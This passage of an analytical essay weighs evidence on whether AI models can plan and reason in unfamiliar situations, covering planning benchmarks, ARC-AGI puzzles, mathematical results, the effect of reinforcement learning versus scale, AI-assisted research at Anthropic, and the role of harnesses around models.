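Marcus predicted that a $100 billion model would reason and plan badly in unexpected situations. To test that prediction, researchers have to control how unfamiliar a task is as well as how hard it is, because a very hard problem can be more familiar to a model than an easy one. For example, the web holds thousands of solved competition problems, but nobody may have written down how a particular office handles its late invoices.

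Take a model that plans delivery routes. A situation can be unfamiliar to it in three increasing grades:

- New instances of a known type: the addresses are new, but the model has seen many routes of the same length.
- Larger instances: the rules are the same, but the model has to plan 500 stops and has never seen a route with more than 20.
- New rules: the roads work in some way that nobody has explained, and the model has to find out how before it can plan.

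The same score means different things depending on the model's training data. Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of routes after training on thousands of solved routes of the same length. It has learned to solve that type of route, and may still fail on anything longer. If every route in its training data was less than half as long, it must have learned a method that also works on longer routes.

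Outsiders can rarely tell which of these is true of a commercial model, because developers don't publish their training data. Zhao and colleagues knew exactly which sums their small networks had seen, because they made the training data themselves. With commercial models, researchers have to disguise problems, enlarge them or invent new ones, and hope that nothing similar was in the data.

### Planning when the rules are known

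In these tests, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A program can check every action, so a model gets no credit for a plan that only sounds right. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known collection of such problems. In its Blocksworld problems, a model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but changes the names, for example from "pick up" to "attack". A model that works only from the stated rules should do equally well on both.

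In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1:

| Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
| --- | --- |
| Blocksworld with 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% |
| The same problems with disguised names | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld with 6 to 20 blocks | 23.6% |

The model had not mastered Blocksworld, despite its high score in the first row. But it did far better on the disguised problems than its predecessors, none of which had solved even 5% of them.

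Newer models have nearly solved PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, solved an average of 97% of the problems in four categories, two of which had disguised names. It did this without the paper's own method, in which a model writes a formal description of the problem and a conventional planning program solves it. The method raised GPT-5-mini's average from 77% to 92%, and GPT-5.4 also did much better with it.

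### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

PlanBench problems are small, so success on them doesn't show how well models handle larger ones. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple studied this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

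"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size. The models could write a chain of thought, but they had to list every move themselves instead of running a program. On the easiest puzzles, versions without a chain of thought did as well or better. On medium ones, the chain of thought helped. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's success rate fell to about zero.

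Two other results seemed to show that the models weren't really reasoning. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote shorter chains of thought, although it had plenty of tokens left. And when the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. He credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. One of the four puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, so the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable versions of it. On the Tower of Hanoi, some models had stopped early and written that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves,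 several models handled 15 disks with very high accuracy.

The objection about River Crossing is correct for the larger puzzles, but the other two are weaker. Lawsen estimates that a model with 64,000 tokens has room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks in Tower of Hanoi, yet most models failed before nine. He also admits that he ran too few trials for a firm result. Many programming textbooks include a program that solves Tower of Hanoi, so a model that writes one may be recalling a familiar answer.

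*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It let the model solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. On River Crossing, the model solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones.

The way small errors accumulate over long tasks explains much of the sudden failure on the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves:

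| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would seem to lose the ability to solve the puzzle between five disks and nine, even though its method hadn't changed. This would also explain why giving the model the algorithm didn't help, since a model that already knows the method but makes slips in carrying it out gains nothing from reading it again.

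Slips can't explain every failure, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. But it failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and typically went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. If they are right, this result supports Marcus better than the collapse does, because familiarity with the puzzle would have mattered more than the number of moves.

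### What newer models can plan

The best evidence that later models can plan comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The researchers generated 360 new problems of eight types from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for conventional planning programs. The new Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The models could write a chain of thought but had no tools. To test whether the models relied on familiar words, the researchers also replaced every name with a random string.

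| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The conventional planners had half an hour per problem on a single processor. A language model needs far more hardware and energy, so few people would use one for a problem they could state this precisely. But a language model, unlike the planners, can read an email that describes the problem.

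In its chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure alone, despite the random names. One was Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. It could then have used whatever it remembered about those types. It never recognised the other four. But with random names it solved seven fewer problems in the types it recognised and seven fewer in the types it didn't, so recognition can't account for much of its success.

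These results contradict the general claim that language models can't plan, but the best of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still left 115 of the 360 problems unsolved. On Rovers, which involves planning the work of several exploration vehicles, it solved 16 of 45, while a standard planner called LAMA solved 34. The researchers also accepted any valid plan, however long, and finding the shortest plan is much harder.

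Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) give a more pessimistic account in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, graph colouring and Rubik's Cube, at five or six levels of difficulty. The models could reason at length but had no tools, and a program rejected any answer that broke a rule. Average success fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels.

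Models varied widely around that average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, started failing early on many of the puzzles, while GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. On Boolean satisfiability, where a model has to make a set of logical statements true together, most models failed from the third level on, but GPT-5 Pro passed all six. Every model failed the hardest water-jug puzzle, and almost all of them failed Sudoku at every level. The researchers recorded only one pass or fail for each model at each level, so any one result could be luck. They also didn't test the flagship models of late 2026.

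Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. They reason that a model following a proper algorithm should get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests pattern matching. The Tower of Hanoi table contradicts this, since a model that follows the right algorithm with 99% accuracy also collapses abruptly. Their own formula for success on long puzzles implies the same. The study is good evidence that these models failed on large puzzles, but weak evidence about why they failed.

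### Planning without writing anything down

All of these models could write out their reasoning. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a simple maze to test how far a model can plan without doing so. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives a single list of all the connections, along with the end of one path, and must immediately name the first point on the way there. Nothing near the centre shows which path is right, so the model has to trace the connections back from the end. The researchers could vary the number of paths and the number of steps separately.

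They trained each model on mazes of a single length and counted a length as solved if the model did detectably better than guessing:

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest path solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Extra training | 3 steps |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | Extra training | 5 steps |
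| GPT-4o | Extra training | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Scale helped much more with the number of paths than with the number of steps. The small network couldn't solve mazes with ten paths even at three steps, while Qwen 2.5 solved them perfectly. But Qwen 3, with 20,000 times as many parameters as the small network, managed only two more steps. At that rate, a model with 11 trillion parameters, which a $100 billion site could train, would manage about one more step than Qwen 3. This estimate is crude, and GPT-5.4 already does better than it implies, though OpenAI hasn't published that model's size.

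Models seem to be limited by what they can discover during training, since they can carry out longer plans than they can learn directly. When Xu and colleagues trained models on mazes of six, seven or eight steps, the models never did better than guessing, but some models trained on shorter mazes could solve mazes of up to eight steps. A model that answers in one go gets useful feedback only if it performs every step correctly, which almost never happens by chance on a long maze. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which even small networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead, because their training included easy mazes as well as hard ones.

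The problem disappeared when the researchers taught models to trace the path in a chain of thought. These models solved mazes of 20 steps, the longest in the study, after only 20 rounds of training. The ceiling matters little, then, for a model with no limit on how much it can write. But it suggests that much of the recent progress in planning came from chain of thought, and that a larger model would still plan only a few steps ahead if it had to answer immediately.

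### Looking ahead before acting

Chain of thought doesn't guarantee good planning either. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent that reasons one step at a time tends to choose whatever looks best at the moment, as a chess player might take a piece without considering the opponent's reply. They tested this with questions that require an agent to move through a network of linked facts, for example from a film to its director, then to the director's birthplace. They also built cases in which the most promising first move leads away from the answer.

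Their own method, FLARE, has the agent simulate several courses of action, normally three steps long. A language model compares the simulated outcomes, and the agent uses the comparison to choose its next action. It takes only that action before planning again.

| | One step at a time | FLARE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fell into a trap on the first move | 56% | 18% |
| Recovered after its first mistake | 5% | 30% |

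Beam search fell into the traps 72% of the time. It keeps several partial plans, but considering more options didn't help because it still ranks them by how good each step looks in the short term.

Wang and colleagues tested two models on a set of difficult questions, using each model in two harnesses. Llama with 8 billion parameters scored 58% in one harness and 74% in the other when it looked ahead. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 58% and 69% when it chose one step at a time. Lookahead thus improved Llama's scores at least as much as switching to GPT-4o would have.

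Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent that scores each step separately can do arbitrarily badly, however good its scores are. The proof is sound for agents that work this way, but a language model can write "if I take this path, I will get stuck later" in its chain of thought and choose differently. The main comparison used only Llama and GPT-4o models, which had no RL training in long chains of thought. In a separate test with simulated household tasks, an agent trained with RL succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. Training can apparently teach an agent most of what FLARE adds from outside, at least on tasks it has practised.

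A different design can help even very small models. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained small networks from scratch to carry out single steps of a planning procedure. An external memory stores the instructions for later steps, and the network receives only the one it needs, so a long history doesn't interfere with its work. The networks solved more than 99% of new Blocksworld problems. A version with a simpler memory solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks, which takes over a million moves.

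These networks can only solve these puzzles, and the researchers taught them the right procedure for each one, so they are not evidence that a model could find a procedure for itself. But they do show that a next-token predictor can follow a very long plan, and that the failures at eight or nine disks do not mark a fixed limit for this kind of network.

### Puzzles with rules to discover

The planning tests all state the rules. In 2019, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test in which the model has to work out the rules itself, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The model then has to apply that rule to a new grid and get the result exactly right.

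Here is a puzzle with invented grids that follows the rule of one of the published examples. In the first pair, a 3 × 3 grid with a diagonal line becomes a 9 × 9 grid with a diagonal line. The rule might be to extend the line. In the second pair, the small grid has two coloured cells at the left of its top row:

```
■ ■ ·        ■ ■ · ■ ■ · · · ·
· · ·   →    (eight empty rows below)
· · ·
```

Extending the line would give an unbroken row, so that rule is wrong. The rule that fits both pairs is to replace each coloured cell with a copy of the whole small grid, and each empty cell with an empty block. Applying it to a new grid gives:

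```
■ · ■        ■ · ■ · · · ■ · ■
· · ·   →    · · · · · · · · ·
· ■ ·        · ■ · · · · · ■ ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · ■ · ■ · · ·
             · · · · · · · · ·
             · · · · ■ · · · ·
```

*H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) found that people solved an average of 76% of ARC's public training puzzles and 64% of its harder public evaluation puzzles. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, each combine several rules.

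ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with human players.

| Test | People | Early model results | Later model results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64% on average (public evaluation puzzles) | GPT-3: 0%; GPT-4o: about 5% | o3 preview: 76–88% (December 2024); Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98% (2026) |
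| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% on average | Below 10% (March 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Solved every game | 0.5% (March 2026) | Claude Opus 5: 30% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra: 63% (September 2026) |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published most of the model results. The human and model figures for ARC-AGI-1 come from different sets of puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable.

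In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two official scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The foundation uses this score for comparisons with other models, and it is about twice the 30% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long game.

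Both scores are from the same day, so the difference comes from the harness. In the standard harness, Astra apparently worked out enough to play many of the games but lost track of things it had learned. The higher score shows that Astra and OpenAI's software together can discover the rules of these games about as efficiently as people do, but not whether the model deserves the credit. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is an AGI.

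These results are the strongest evidence against Marcus's prediction, because the games require a player to act sensibly before learning the rules. But a new game can have unfamiliar rules and still belong to a familiar type. The foundation publishes sample games, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar ones. OpenAI used most of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles to train the version of o3 that did so well on that test. After this sort of practice, a model can assume in a new game that there is a goal, that a few controls matter and that experimenting is safe. It may have no basis for these assumptions in an unexpected situation at work.

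### New results in mathematics

The solution to an unsolved problem can't be in the training data, so research mathematics is a good test of whether models can go beyond what people have written. Before 2026, developers mostly tested models on problems with known but unpublished answers, such as those in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of that tier in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026.

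OpenAI has since claimed results on open problems, as its models reached the lower losses described earlier. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). They include a result on where the Riemann zeta function can't be zero and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. The same model had produced an earlier claimed result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

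Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust OpenAI or the model about the logic. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and valuable. OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, and these remain unconfirmed until other mathematicians have worked through them.

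Anthropic's best-known claim of a discovery in 2026 came in September, when the company said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen responded in The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. No program can determine how much of the discovery was Claude's. If the group is right, the problem was far more familiar to the model than it appeared from Anthropic's announcement.

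### Checkable answers and unlimited practice

A sceptic can accept all the machine-checked results and still doubt that we can learn much from them about unexpected situations. Mathematics suits RL because a proof checker can score each attempt with little computing and almost no errors. A model can attempt millions of problems, fail at nearly all of them and learn from the rest. It can do the same on an open problem, because a thousand wrong proofs waste only computing time. ARC puzzles and planning problems have the same advantages.

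The Waymo car that met a pickup being towed backwards had one attempt and a few seconds, with no sign that its prediction was wrong until it hit the pickup. Many unexpected situations in offices allow more time, but responses to them are no easier to score. If a customer makes an odd complaint, several replies may be reasonable, and a bad one may cause harm months later. The difficulty of scoring may also be why models designed no useful tests of AI systems for METR.

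This objection limits how far the mathematical results carry over, but it doesn't rule out all transfer. Amodei expects broad training to produce general skills, and some skills that models practise on checkable tasks, such as trying a second approach or noticing a contradiction, are useful elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of its planning ability when the researchers replaced every familiar name with a random string. Astra did well on games whose rules it had to work out for itself.

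To measure how much of a model's skill carries over, researchers would have to train it only on checkable tasks and then test it on unfamiliar work that experts judge by hand. Such tests are slow and expensive, and experts often disagree. They are also hard to repeat, because once developers know about an unfamiliar situation, they can train the next model on it.

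## How much of the progress came from scale

GPT-6 Astra solves problems that GPT-4 could not, and OpenAI probably trained it with 40 to 50 times as much computation. But we can't credit the improvement to the extra computation, because OpenAI changed almost everything else too. Astra learned from better text by better methods, went through far more reinforcement learning (RL), and writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It also often works inside a harness. To find out what one of these changes contributes, researchers have to vary it and hold the others fixed:

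| What changed | What it adds | How to isolate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | More parameters and more text, so the model learns rarer patterns | Train several sizes by the same method |
| Algorithms and data | A lower loss from the same computation | Use the methods and data of different years with equal computation |
| RL | A higher chance that an attempt succeeds | Test one base model before and after RL, with answers of equal length |
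| Thinking time | More computation before the answer | Give one model different limits on its chain of thought |
| Harness | Tools, memory and checks | Run one model in different harnesses |

Even with perfect experiments, the share of progress attributed to scale would depend on the order in which we count the changes, because they can reinforce each other. Suppose a small model scores 10% on some test and a large one 20%, and that RL raises the small one to 30% and the large one to 60%. Together, the larger size and RL add 50 points. Size accounts for 10 of them if we enlarge the model first and for 30 if we apply RL first.

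### DeepSeek's experiment on one base model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an unusually clean test of RL. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL to a finished base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked solutions. The better-known R1 went through further stages, partly to make its answers readable. The base model and R1-Zero both have 671 billion parameters and use 37 billion of them for each token.

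The training problems had answers that a program could check. For each one, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the program scored them. The training method then compared each score with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and right attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, their scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

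R1-Zero's results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for high-school students, improved enormously:

| | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Before RL, one attempt | 15.6% |
| After RL, one attempt | 77.9% |
| After RL, most common of 16 answers | 86.7% |

None of this progress came from a larger network, and very little came from more training compute. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 attempts each, or about 5 million attempts. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, this would have taken only about 2% as much computation as pretraining, by the usual rules of thumb.

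The experiment doesn't separate the effect of RL from the effect of longer thinking, however. R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length after 8,200 steps, both the length and the score jumped. A test that separated the two would compare the model's scores before and after RL with the same number of tokens. The difference affects cost, because a company pays for RL once but pays for a long chain of thought every time a customer asks a question.

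Some of the gain may also be less impressive than it looks. A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions, so part of what R1-Zero learned was to give an answer in the required form. DeepSeek also attributes much of the success to pretraining. The base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

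### Whether RL creates abilities or draws them out

If RL only selects from what a base model can already do, then the model's abilities come from pretraining and are limited by it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* will solve it at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

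An invented case with two problems shows how RL could improve a model and narrow it at the same time:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| After RL | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after RL training. The mathematics tests started from base models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%,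 while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

Given enough tries, a base model could reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest questions that the models had solved on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the RL version for 23 of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard.

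This is good evidence about RL as academics practised it in early 2025, on fairly small models and with modest amounts of training. When the researchers increased the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, the RL model improved slightly at high *k*, but the base model still eventually outperformed it. They leave open whether much more RL would change the result.

Treating "the base model can do it" as a yes-or-no question is also a problem. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. RL would only have made each step more probable, and the base model already knew every step, but nobody could ever have got the finished task out of the base model. This difference is hardest to see on problems that a model can solve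 within 128 attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that RL can go beyond the base model if the training follows a curriculum. DeepSeek's formula suggests why the order of problems could matter. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but after practice on easier ones it may solve the hard one occasionally, and RL can then use those successes to improve it. The maze experiments by Xu and colleagues fit this explanation, since their models learned nothing from long mazes alone, while earlier work that mixed easy mazes with hard ones made much more progress.

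Yue and colleagues agree that one kind of post-training, distillation, adds abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on chains of thought written by a stronger one. A model with 7 billion parameters distilled from R1 outperformed its base model however many attempts both were given. The small model owes part of its ability to a network about a hundred times larger, so counting only the computation used in its own training would leave out some of the contribution of scale.

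### Capability and loss from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's models provide a rough version of DeepSeek's experiment at the frontier. The company's pretraining loss barely moved from 2023 to late 2025, so Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

OpenAI went in two directions from about the same starting point. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a bigger base model put GPT-4.5 ten points above GPT-4o, while RL and a long chain of thought put o1 15.5 points above GPT-4o with no change in pretraining loss. Scale helped, but RL and thinking time helped more and cost OpenAI's customers less. The gains continued after o1. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 on its own index and o3, released four months later, at 147.1, though o3's pretraining loss was only 0.002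 lower. If pretraining limits what RL can elicit, OpenAI had not reached that limit with o1. Training GPT-4.5 the way o1 was trained would show whether the two gains add up or reinforce each other.

The industry-wide trend looks similar. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 8-point difference probably overstates how much reasoning contributed. Once developers found that RL worked, they put most of their effort into it, so the 6-point rate probably understates what they could have achieved by making models larger.

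The faster progress also began too early for built-in chain of thought to be the only cause. Lines fitted to the index get steeper in early 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and several models without a built-in chain of thought are already on the steeper part. Better training data is an obvious candidate for another cause.

RL may also raise benchmark scores more than it raises general ability. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that progress accelerated on three of them around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In that test, a model has five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what developers have been training for. However, the test has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a real acceleration could be hard to detect.

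### The same ability for less computation

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same loss with less computation, so people often express their effect as a multiplier on compute. Patel and Han's experiments with small models imply that data and methods together had the same effect as about 44 times as much compute over the six years to 2025, or 1.9 times a year. Aschenbrenner assumed 3.2 times a year, or half an order of magnitude.

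These two rates give a range for the share of pretraining progress since GPT-4 that came from larger runs. The calculation below covers the three and a half years to Astra's release and measures each contribution on a logarithmic scale. For Anthropic, it uses McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, or five times GPT-4's compute.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Most Claude models of 2026 |
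| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation compared with GPT-4 | About 45 times | At most 5 times |
| Gain from algorithms and data | 9 to 56 times | 9 to 56 times |
| **Share from more computation** | **49–63%** | **At most 29–42%** |

So more computation may account for half or more of the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining and much less of Anthropic's. Anthropic's real share is probably even lower. Its best models score about as well as OpenAI's, and if they are below the limit, Anthropic must have gained more from algorithms, data or RL than is assumed in the table.

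The table understates the contribution of scale in two ways. First, some algorithms may work, or be discovered, only at large scale. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) suggests this could be true of much of the progress in algorithms, in which case that progress would be much slower if training runs stopped growing. Second, the figures cover only the computation for the model itself. If Anthropic trains a model partly on text that a larger model wrote, some of the larger model's training compute should be counted too.

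### How much of Anthropic's progress comes from AI

By 2026, AI systems were producing some of the better algorithms. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks investigating and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

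METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is sure that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

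METR's explanation covers only the speedup in progress, so compute could still matter. If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 1.9. AI assistance contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, which is 38% of all current progress. Progress at the old rate makes up more than half of the current total, and growth in compute could be responsible for any part of that.

The estimate of 1.9 is also fragile. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It also depends partly on models Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that an earlier estimate, from before the newest internal models, was about 1.7. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

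Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and might help others go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it means that the people who know how Anthropic's progress divides between compute and ideas have decided not to say. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it hard to say by how much.

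Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. If that were accurate, a twelvefold gain in productivity would have produced less than a twofold gain in progress. Perhaps the employees overestimate how much the model helps them, or perhaps research depends heavily on things that AI doesn't increase, such as the chips for experiments. Davidson takes the doubling as evidence against a strong version of the second explanation, since compute hadn't grown any faster, but he still thinks a shortage of compute could slow research later.

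OpenAI's chief scientist expects the largest effect to come in pretraining. He points out that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and thinks AI could find many such insights at once as early as 2027. If he is right, pretraining will improve rapidly for reasons largely unrelated to the price of a data center.

### Marcus's claim that the new systems are hybrids

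Marcus credits much of the progress to the conventional programming that companies now put around their models. "Everybody does it now, but nobody wants to admit it", he said in the November 2026 interview (in translation). He calls the result neurosymbolic AI, because it combines a neural network with symbolic AI, the older tradition of writing rules by hand. He proposed this kind of combination in a March 2022 essay, so he regards products like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as proof that he was right.

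An estimate based on the code of Claude Code's harness, which Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026, supports his view. Infobae reports that researchers at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and UCL in London estimated that 98.4% of the more than 500,000 lines were infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

Lines of code are a poor measure of what makes a system intelligent. They leave out what the model learned, which is stored in its parameters and which nobody wrote as code. Most software consists largely of menus, error messages and permissions, and the length of that code doesn't show how much it contributes. To find out, someone would have to replace the model or the harness and see how the results change.

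Rules outside the model help with some things. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to produce answers in an exact format. It scored 93% on OpenAI's test, and reached 100% only when OpenAI added a rule that made any other format impossible. The columnist in Infobae, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose track of the task. Harnesses now check the work before accepting it as finished, keep notes outside the model, and give parts of the task to fresh copies of the model. He thinks these methods and larger models both contributed to the improvement.

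On the opposing view, which follows from OpenAI's account of prompting and RL, the harness only applies what the model learned in training. The 1980s programs called expert systems contained a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules. A harness like Claude Code's manages files and permissions but knows nothing about the subject of the work. Several findings could separate the two views:

| Test | For Marcus | For the opposing view | Result so far |
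| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a minimal harness and change the model | Scores hardly rise | Scores rise a lot | The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and November 2026 |
| Keep the model and change the harness | Scores rise a lot | Scores hardly rise | Claude Fable 5.2 rose from 79.3% to 97.7%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 63.9% to 99.1% |
| Examine what the harness does | It does the reasoning, as a planning program would | It handles memory, tools and permissions | Mostly the second, in Claude Code |
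| Follow the harness as models improve | It needs more and more rules | Developers can delete rules | Anthropic deletes some with each new model |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores reported by Infobae support the opposing view but don't prove it. Changing the model added about 80 points, while changing the harness added 18 to 35. A harness that suits the model clearly helps, but in March even the best models failed almost completely with the minimal one. It would help to know how those older models do in the newer harness. If they still fail, the harness only helps a model that can nearly play the games already.

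The improvement with the minimal harness doesn't isolate the effect of scale either, because the newer models also had more RL, perhaps including practice on similar games and on using tools. A model may learn an ability while working inside a harness and keep it without one, which makes it hard to say whether to attribute the ability to the model or the harness.

The main evidence for the last two rows comes from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. He said in July that his team removes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model, and that apart from the visual interface, almost everything that remains is security, permissions and automatic checks. Cherny works for Anthropic and has an interest in making the model look good. In principle, researchers could check his account independently by classifying the code of successive versions and seeing which parts shrink.

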